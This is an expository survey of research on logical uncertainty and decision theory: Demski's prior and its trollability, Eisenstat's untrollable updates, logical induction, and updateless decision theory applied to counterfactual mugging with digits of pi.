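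Conditioning on □t instead of t gives little protection. The formula ◊x, short for ¬□¬x, means that Peano arithmetic does not refute x. By a similar argument, there is a theorem t for which conditioning on □(x→t) at least halves the odds of ◊x. In GLS, x implies ◊x, so the probability of x has to fall too. Demski also proved that one can insert extra theorems into any sequence of updates so that the probability of some sentence repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. By June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski had concluded that the GLS prior solves the two-update problem but lacks essentially every other good property that researchers had wanted from logical updates.

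A remark from a discussion at MIRI suggested a possible solution. A person who sees only red balls come out of a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone is picking them at random or picking red ones on purpose. Likewise, a reasoner who learns a theorem should take into account how that theorem was selected. Demski did not yet know how to model this.

### Conditioning on what comes next

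Sam Eisenstat found a simple way to make learning a proof a Bayesian update, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It again uses the Demski prior, with sentences drawn from a distribution μ, but requires only propositional consistency. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the resulting list of sentences as the order in which the reasoner learns them. When the nth proof arrives and proves x, the reasoner conditions on S_n = x, where S_n is the nth sentence on the list. It therefore updates on x being the nth sentence announced, not merely on x being true.

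Suppose that the announcements so far have not settled φ. The next draw could be φ, with a chance of at least μ(φ), and φ would then be true. It could also be ¬φ, with a chance of at least μ(¬φ). So however many theorems the reasoner has seen,

μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ).

No choice of theorems can push an undecided sentence past these bounds. The trolling proof does not apply because it assumes that conditioning on x→t removes part of the weight of x and none of the weight of ¬x. Here the reasoner conditions on when x→t appeared, and later sentences are still drawn at random from μ.

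This can make a large difference. In a made-up example, the process draws only from x, ten unrelated sentences t₁, …, t₁₀, and their negations, with equal weights. At the start, all eleven sentences behave like fair coins. Conditioning on the ten implications x→t₁, …, x→t₁₀ lowers the probability of x from 1/2 to 1/1025. If the implications are instead announced before any draws, the probability falls only to about 1/11. Drawing x makes all ten others true, so x can still come out true if it is drawn early. Each further implication also lowers the probability by less than the previous one, as Demski had wanted when the coin flips failed.

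The bounds alone would allow the probability to oscillate forever, so the post also proves that it converges. The proof uses a finite set of sentences Φ that includes φ and carries nearly all the weight of μ. If Φ is large enough, the process will almost certainly draw φ before it draws anything outside Φ, whatever the announcements have been. That draw settles φ if nothing has settled it already. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in Φ, so the announcements eventually stop ruling out new combinations. After that, announcements can affect φ only through sentences outside Φ, and this influence can be made arbitrarily small by enlarging Φ.

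The same argument shows that the limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually learns, not on the order in which it learns them. If these include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a fully coherent distribution over complete theories that extend Peano arithmetic. At every finite stage, the reasoner can compute the current probabilities to any desired accuracy.

### That a sentence is true, and that it was announced

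In the Demski prior, taking x as an axiom has the same effect as conditioning on x being the first sentence drawn. In Eisenstat's version, the first sentence drawn is also the first one announced. The post does not draw the conclusion, but it follows from the definition, because either way the later draws have to be consistent with x and with one another. So for every sentence φ,

P_∅(φ | S₁ = x) = P_{x}(φ),

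where the right-hand side is the prior built from the theory whose only axiom is x. Repeating the step shows that conditioning on x₁, …, x_n as the first n announcements gives the same result as taking all n of them as axioms.

The logical update is therefore also a Bayesian update, but on different evidence. Conditioning on x gives the probabilities given that x is true, while adding x as an axiom gives the probabilities given that x was announced before anything else. Both answers are right for this process, and they need not agree. In the example with two fair coins, they give A probabilities of 2/3 and 5/8 respectively.

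This also deals with the proof version of the problem. The original sampling program had to remove a sentence whenever a longer search found a contradiction, which was not a Bayesian step. Here the program can check propositional consistency completely, so it never has to remove a sentence. If a contradiction needs a longer proof, the reasoner learns of it from an announcement and conditions on that.

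But the probabilities have not changed. P_T(φ) still differs from P_∅(φ|T), and Garrabrant's theorem about conditional probability still holds. Anyone who objects that the logical update gives too little credit for successful predictions can object to Eisenstat's update for the same reason. The reasoner also has to know which kind of evidence has arrived. If a computer prints a theorem, the update depends on whether the printout counts as the next announcement or only as a sign that the theorem is true.

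The model of announcements is also unrealistic, because neither theorem provers nor trolls draw sentences at random from a fixed distribution. In the comments on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), one reader called the way the prior avoids trolling "a bit cheaty" for this reason. After any number of hand-picked theorems, the reasoner still treats the next one as a random draw. The bounds still hold, but only because the reasoner never learns anything about how the source chooses sentences.

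Another commenter pointed out that the bounds are weak for most sentences. The weights in μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above, say, 0.001. A troll may still be able to move all the others across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 before they converge. This seems especially awkward for a general claim about all numbers, because its infinitely many instances are much alike but have very different bounds. Convergence ensures that the swings eventually become small, but it puts no useful limit on how long that takes. Demski still thought the best available method was logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) had developed and which does not quite use Bayesian updates.

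Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to let the reasoner learn more from the announcements. Eisenstat's process applies one fixed constraint, propositional consistency. Appel's draws random programs that each accept or reject a list of sentences within a time limit, and it keeps those that accept everything announced so far. One program might enforce a law of logic, and another might reject any list that contradicts a computer whose outputs have been reliable. When the programs disagree about whether φ or ¬φ should come next, the process chooses between them at random, in proportion to the weight of the programs on each side, and discards the programs on the other side. The constraints that survive are those that hold for the real theorems.

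This would restore something that Eisenstat's prior lacks, a way to become confident in a source whose claims are too hard to check. But Appel found a problem with constraints that can eventually reject both φ and ¬φ. The process discards them when that happens, so a reasoner who looks far enough ahead becomes nearly certain that a rule that has always held will one day fail. Appel also saw a conflict with predicting the announcements. The process has to reach φ or ¬φ fairly soon to be computable in a known time, but a good forecaster may have good reason to expect neither to appear for an astronomically long time.

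## Deciding before and after a proof is known

Demski also wanted updates on proofs to be Bayesian because an agent that conditions on evidence can plan ahead for what it will learn. If proofs change its beliefs in some other way, it may later abandon plans it had good reason to make.

### A bet on a digit of π

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict for ordinary observations. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) formalizes one version of UDT, in which the agent chooses the policy f that maximizes E(U | the agent's policy is f), where U is utility and E is the average according to the agent's prior. The agent then follows f whatever it observes, and never updates its prior.

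The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised with a coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with a digit of π. Suppose Omega, an imaginary being that can predict people, computes the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, Omega asks you for $100. If it is 1, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 if it were 0. Omega now tells you that the digit is 0 and asks for the money. For someone who considers 0 and 1 equally likely, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing.

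An agent that keeps proving theorems will not stick to this policy. Once it proves that the digit is 0, its improved estimate of the prior gives no weight to the case where Omega pays out, so under the same rule as before, paying is now worth −$100. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* describes this as "dumb" agents not wanting to become "smart" agents. Unlike observations, proofs change the prior the agent uses.

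An AI that cannot compute the digit might have to write a program that can, and that program would face Omega in its place. Telling the program to pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 on one value of the digit and loses $100 on the other. In 2012, Vladimir Slepnev had already argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that an AI willing to bet on digits of π must therefore keep an unchanging "logical prior" and go on paying even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

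Garrabrant had a different argument for paying, which Demski reports from memory. Omega has to simulate you to find out what you would do, so you might be inside the simulation, looking at a faked proof. In the simulation you would want to pay, so that the real you gets $10,000. You can't tell which situation you are in, so you should follow the policy you would have endorsed beforehand.

In December 2015 Demski made a similar point with a story about bets. Omega offers Sandy bets on digits of π that are too distant for either of them to predict, at odds that favour Sandy. Omega cannot force her to pay, but it can predict whether she will, and it makes no offer to someone who would default. If the bet is on a coin toss, an updateless Sandy pays when she loses, because a policy of paying was worth having before the toss. But when the bet is on a digit, she can use the proof that she lost to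 improve her estimate of the prior. The new estimate leaves out the case where she won, so paying looks like a pure loss and she refuses, which Omega foresees and so never offers the bet.

Demski saw two objections. One was that he had not fully specified how Sandy makes decisions. The other was that Omega's predictions already assume some notion of what she would do in other circumstances, and the story may simply be imposing that notion on her.

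### Consistency checks as chance events

Sandy could keep her word by freezing her estimate of the prior, but then she could never use another proof. Demski proposed treating the results of consistency checks like observations. The agent would choose a policy that specifies what to do for each possible series of observations and check results, and the actual check results would only determine which part of the policy applies.

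To compare such policies, the agent needs probabilities for the checks. Demski suggested drawing random sentences as in the Demski prior, but replacing the real search for contradictions with a random process. For example, the chance that the process declares a given set of sentences inconsistent could be 1/4 at the first step and halve at each later step, for a total of 1/2.

In the digit example, the imagined check might rule out either 0 or 1. If both are equally likely, the best policy includes paying when the check rules out 1. When the real check rules out 1, the agent pays, because the proof has not changed the weights it used to choose the policy. Demski expected that in most other problems the agent would act much as if it had updated. He had not written out the formulas and did not know what to do if several policies tied for best.

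The proposal also gives a meaning to *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would follow if a mathematical fact were otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot supply them, because everything follows from a contradiction. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) points out that Omega needs one to work out what you would have done if the digit had been different. An agent that knows its own program needs them too, because its action is the output of a fixed computation, and considering any other action means imagining that the computation has a different output. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, argues that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments has to handle such cases. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* objects that nobody has given a good account of logical counterfactuals,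 and that reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to contradictions.

With random checks, "if the digit had been 1" means "if the check had ruled out 0". That event has positive probability, so the agent can condition on it. Demski argued that the correct notion of logical counterfactual is the one an agent would modify itself to use if it didn't already. Sandy's losses would give her a reason to adopt the notion based on random checks.

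Demski first thought of the device while working on the two-update problem, and called it a "cheater's solution". He later offered it, half-jokingly, in a discussion about whether estimates of the Demski prior could be calibrated before they converge. Calibration would mean, for example, that sentences with current estimates between 0.6 and 0.7 have eventual probabilities that average between 0.6 and 0.7. The group thought this was probably impossible but found no proof.

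If the agent treats the check as random, its estimates are calibrated according to its own beliefs, and discovering a contradiction becomes an ordinary Bayesian update. But real consistency checks are not random, so the actual changes in the estimates may be quite predictable. To get good probabilities this way, the agent would need a good model of which sets of sentences are consistent, which is itself a question of logic. Demski had therefore thought that the idea did little to solve the two-update problem. He now saw a use for it in decision theory, where a policy needs weights for cases that later turn out to be logically impossible.

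### A Dutch book argument for conditioning on proofs

Demski next looked for a reason why updates on proofs *should* be Bayesian. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Dutch book arguments are a standard defence of the laws of probability, but they usually assume that every bet eventually pays out or fails. A bet on an undecidable sentence may do neither. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, this weakens the usual conclusion that P(φ∨ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) to P(φ∨ψ) ≥ P(φ) + P(ψ). A bookie who tried to exploit an agent with P(φ∨ψ) > P(φ) + P(ψ) might have to pay out on φ∨ψ without ever learning which of the two was true.

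The argument about updates uses bets made at different times. Suppose an agent gives A∧B probability 1/3 conditional on its theorem prover reporting a proof of A∨B, but would move to 1/4 after such a report. A bookie sells the agent a bet for $4 that pays $12 if A∧B is true, with a refund if no report arrives. If the report does arrive, the bookie buys the bet back for $3 and is $1 ahead. At the start, the bookie also sells the agent a bet that pays $1 if the report arrives, for p dollars, where p is the agent's probability that it will. The bookie then ends up p dollars ahead whether or not the report arrives. The agent can avoid this only by moving to 1/3, the value that Bayes' rule gives.

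The argument's weak step is its assumption about what the bookie knows. Anyone can win money from someone who knows less, so a Dutch book reveals a fault only if the bookie has no more information than the agent. Here the bookie must be able to see what the theorem prover does and use this to settle bets on the sentence that describes it, while the agent may not know that the sentence describes its own prover. Demski admitted that he had little justification for giving the bookie this advantage except that the argument needs it. The bookie must also know in advance that the agent will move to 1/4, or it couldn't tell which side of the first bet to take.

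### Trusting beliefs one cannot predict

This argument helped motivate the GLS prior, which conditions on provability. In June 2016, after the trolling theorem had shown how badly that can go, Demski decided that he had overestimated the importance of Bayesian updates. He had run together two ways in which an agent can endorse its future beliefs:

- *Bayes-endorsement*: after evidence e, the agent's new probability for each sentence φ is P(φ|e).
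- *Plan-endorsement*: the plan that is best according to the new beliefs is also best according to the current ones, on the supposition that the agent will come to hold those new beliefs.

Planning ahead requires only the second. Demski had thought it almost obvious that this also required the first, because an agent that disagrees with its future beliefs should sometimes prefer different plans.

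To show the gap, he stated a stronger form of plan-endorsement, in which the agent defers to its future probabilities if it learns what they are:

P(φ | the new beliefs give φ probability p) = p.

Suppose an agent expects to see a proof e and then run a long calculation that will set its probability for φ to either 0.2 or 0.6, which it considers equally likely. If it trusts the calculation, P(φ|e) is the average, 0.4. The calculation then gives 0.6. Updating on e by Bayes' rule would have given 0.4, so the agent has not followed Bayes' rule, but it trusted the calculation in advance and has no reason to regret the result. Trust would have required P(φ|e) to be 0.6 only if the agent could have predicted the 0.6 from e.

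Reasoning about logic involves many calculations like this. A computationally limited agent may know exactly what evidence it will see and still not know what it will conclude. Demski therefore thought the problem had become easier. A UDT agent might be able to use a very simple prior, as long as it trusted a good logical update, which need not be Bayesian.

### Logical induction

Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, is an update of this kind. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and P_n(φ) is its price on day n. A slow theorem prover announces theorems over time. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares, and their running time grows no faster than some polynomial. A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

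This demand is weaker than ruling out every Dutch book, and it limits the bookies' computing power. The algorithm in the paper simulates the traders and sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. New theorems affect which traders have enough money to keep trading, and so change the prices without using Bayes' rule.

Conditional probabilities can still be defined by the usual ratio, but Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1 because early prices can be badly incoherent. If P₁₇(φ∧ψ) were 0.12 and P₁₇(ψ) were 0.01, for example, the ratio would be 12. They prove that conditioning every day's prices on ψ gives a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. A similar result holds for infinitely many axioms if one conditions the prices for day n on the first n of them. One can therefore start with no axioms and obtain a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic by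 conditioning.

The two updates can still differ, because a theory has many logical inductors. One can add ψ to the theorem prover's axioms and run the algorithm again, or condition the old prices on ψ. Both methods produce logical inductors for the same theory, with the same guarantees, but the theorem does not imply that their prices match. The two prices of a sentence both converge to 1 if the enlarged theory proves it and to 0 if the theory refutes it, but they can converge to different values if the theory does neither.

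The results on self-trust are close to Demski's stronger form of plan-endorsement. The probability that the inductor assigns to a sentence today is approximately the probability it expects to assign on a given later day. Conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, its current probability for φ is at least about p. Both results concern long sequences of sentences, and the errors vanish only in the limit.

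The approximation is partly deliberate. Let φ be the sentence "tomorrow's probability for φ will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so an agent that supposes this should give φ probability 0, not 0.5. Deferring exactly to one's future beliefs would therefore be a mistake for some sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sharp threshold at p with a gradual one.

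A logical inductor also learns to give each possible value of a distant decimal digit of π a probability of about 10 per cent, if no efficient method can predict those digits. By the same theorem, it would give a binary digit even odds. But the paper has no guarantees about logical counterfactuals. In 1993 a mathematician could still say something sensible about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. An inductor's probability that the theorem is false goes to 0 after the proof, and nothing ensures that its probabilities conditional on the theorem being false were reasonable before then.

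### Whether to be updateless about logic

An agent that combines UDT with logical induction must choose its policy on a particular day. If it chooses too early, its probabilities may be nearly arbitrary, but if it waits too long, it may already know the digit and refuse to pay.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who benefits. Sometimes the agent itself gains by ignoring what it has worked out. For example, a predictor with less computing power than the agent might reward it for being predictably willing to give up a small sum. An agent that first computes the prediction will always keep the small sum, and the predictor, foreseeing this, withholds the reward. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, and how large it seems depends entirely on the prior. That prior is hard to choose for logical facts. If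 the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, it is not obvious how many quick primality tests the agent should take into account.

One commenter there raised the further problem that an agent too weak to prove the digit's value is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute, so it can't rule out finding the answer soon. The reply was that a logical inductor could learn from experience that such digits are hard to compute. The commenter then suggested letting the inductor think for a short, fixed time and choose a successor program, but this again leaves open how long that time should be.

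Another response is to give up on being updateless about logic. A participant in one online discussion proposed that agents should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate with others that predict its behaviour. It would lose money in muggings with a logical coin, but these may be rare, and it could sometimes protect itself by committing in advance. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* also favours an agent that is "logically updateful, while updateless about observations".

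The respondent replied that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued about truths of logic and truths of experience. The respondent was unsure whether this matters in practice, and worried more that some other agents might gain in bargaining by committing themselves before they had thought things through. An agent that updates on every computation could not influence whether they do. Committing in advance doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the agent has to choose its commitments before it has done much thinking. The proposer was not convinced that the line is blurred, because given a prior over possible worlds and a defined channel for observations, everything else the agent learns is computation. This seems right for an artificial agent whose designers have specified such a channel, but it doesn't solve the bargaining problem.

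*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 write-up of a discussion with Demski, questions whether counterfactual mugging with a logical coin is a fair problem. To simulate you in a world where the digit of π is different, Omega has to alter your reasoning. But a logical inductor has countless traders that compute π in different ways, some of them disguised, and Omega may not find them all. Two agents that would act identically in reality could then get different rewards because they compute π differently. The same difficulty weakens Garrabrant's argument about faked proofs, since faking one digit consistently would require faking much of the rest of mathematics.

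The post also shows that an agent can gain by learning something before it commits. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $1 if a bit is 0, and gives it $2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid had it been 0. An earlier bit matches this one 75 per cent of the time. Always paying is worth $0.50 on average, while paying only when the earlier bit is 1 is worth ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. The second figure is correct only if Omega keeps the earlier bit fixed when it imagines the other outcome.

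Demski and colleagues make a similar point with a coin of unknown bias and some practice tosses. UDT uses the tosses to estimate the bias if Omega considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, but ignores them if Omega averages over all the tosses you might have seen. Demski and colleagues call the early "prior" of a computationally limited agent "terrible", and want an agent to treat computations as UDT treats the tosses, acting as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. They do not yet know how to achieve this.

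Part of the difficulty is saying what such an agent observes when it thinks. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Eisenstat, called Bayesian Logical Induction, in which the agent observes its entire new list of prices. The construction defines today's probability for φ, conditional on tomorrow's list being Q, as the price Q gives φ. Each day's change is then a Bayesian update on the new list, even if it is not a Bayesian update on the theorem that caused it. This makes the agent trust its future beliefs, but it does not ensure that the agent has sensible expectations about them. The agent could even be certain that its prices will never change, in which case every change would be an update on something it considered impossible.

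In a later essay, Demski still defends UDT against theories that update on everything, but he considers its need for a prior a real drawback and asks which mathematical truths that prior should already contain. He also allows that an agent may refuse to pay Omega. If the agent cares specifically about what happens in the real world, then how the coin landed is partly a question about what it values, and it doesn't have to pay to benefit a version of itself in another world.
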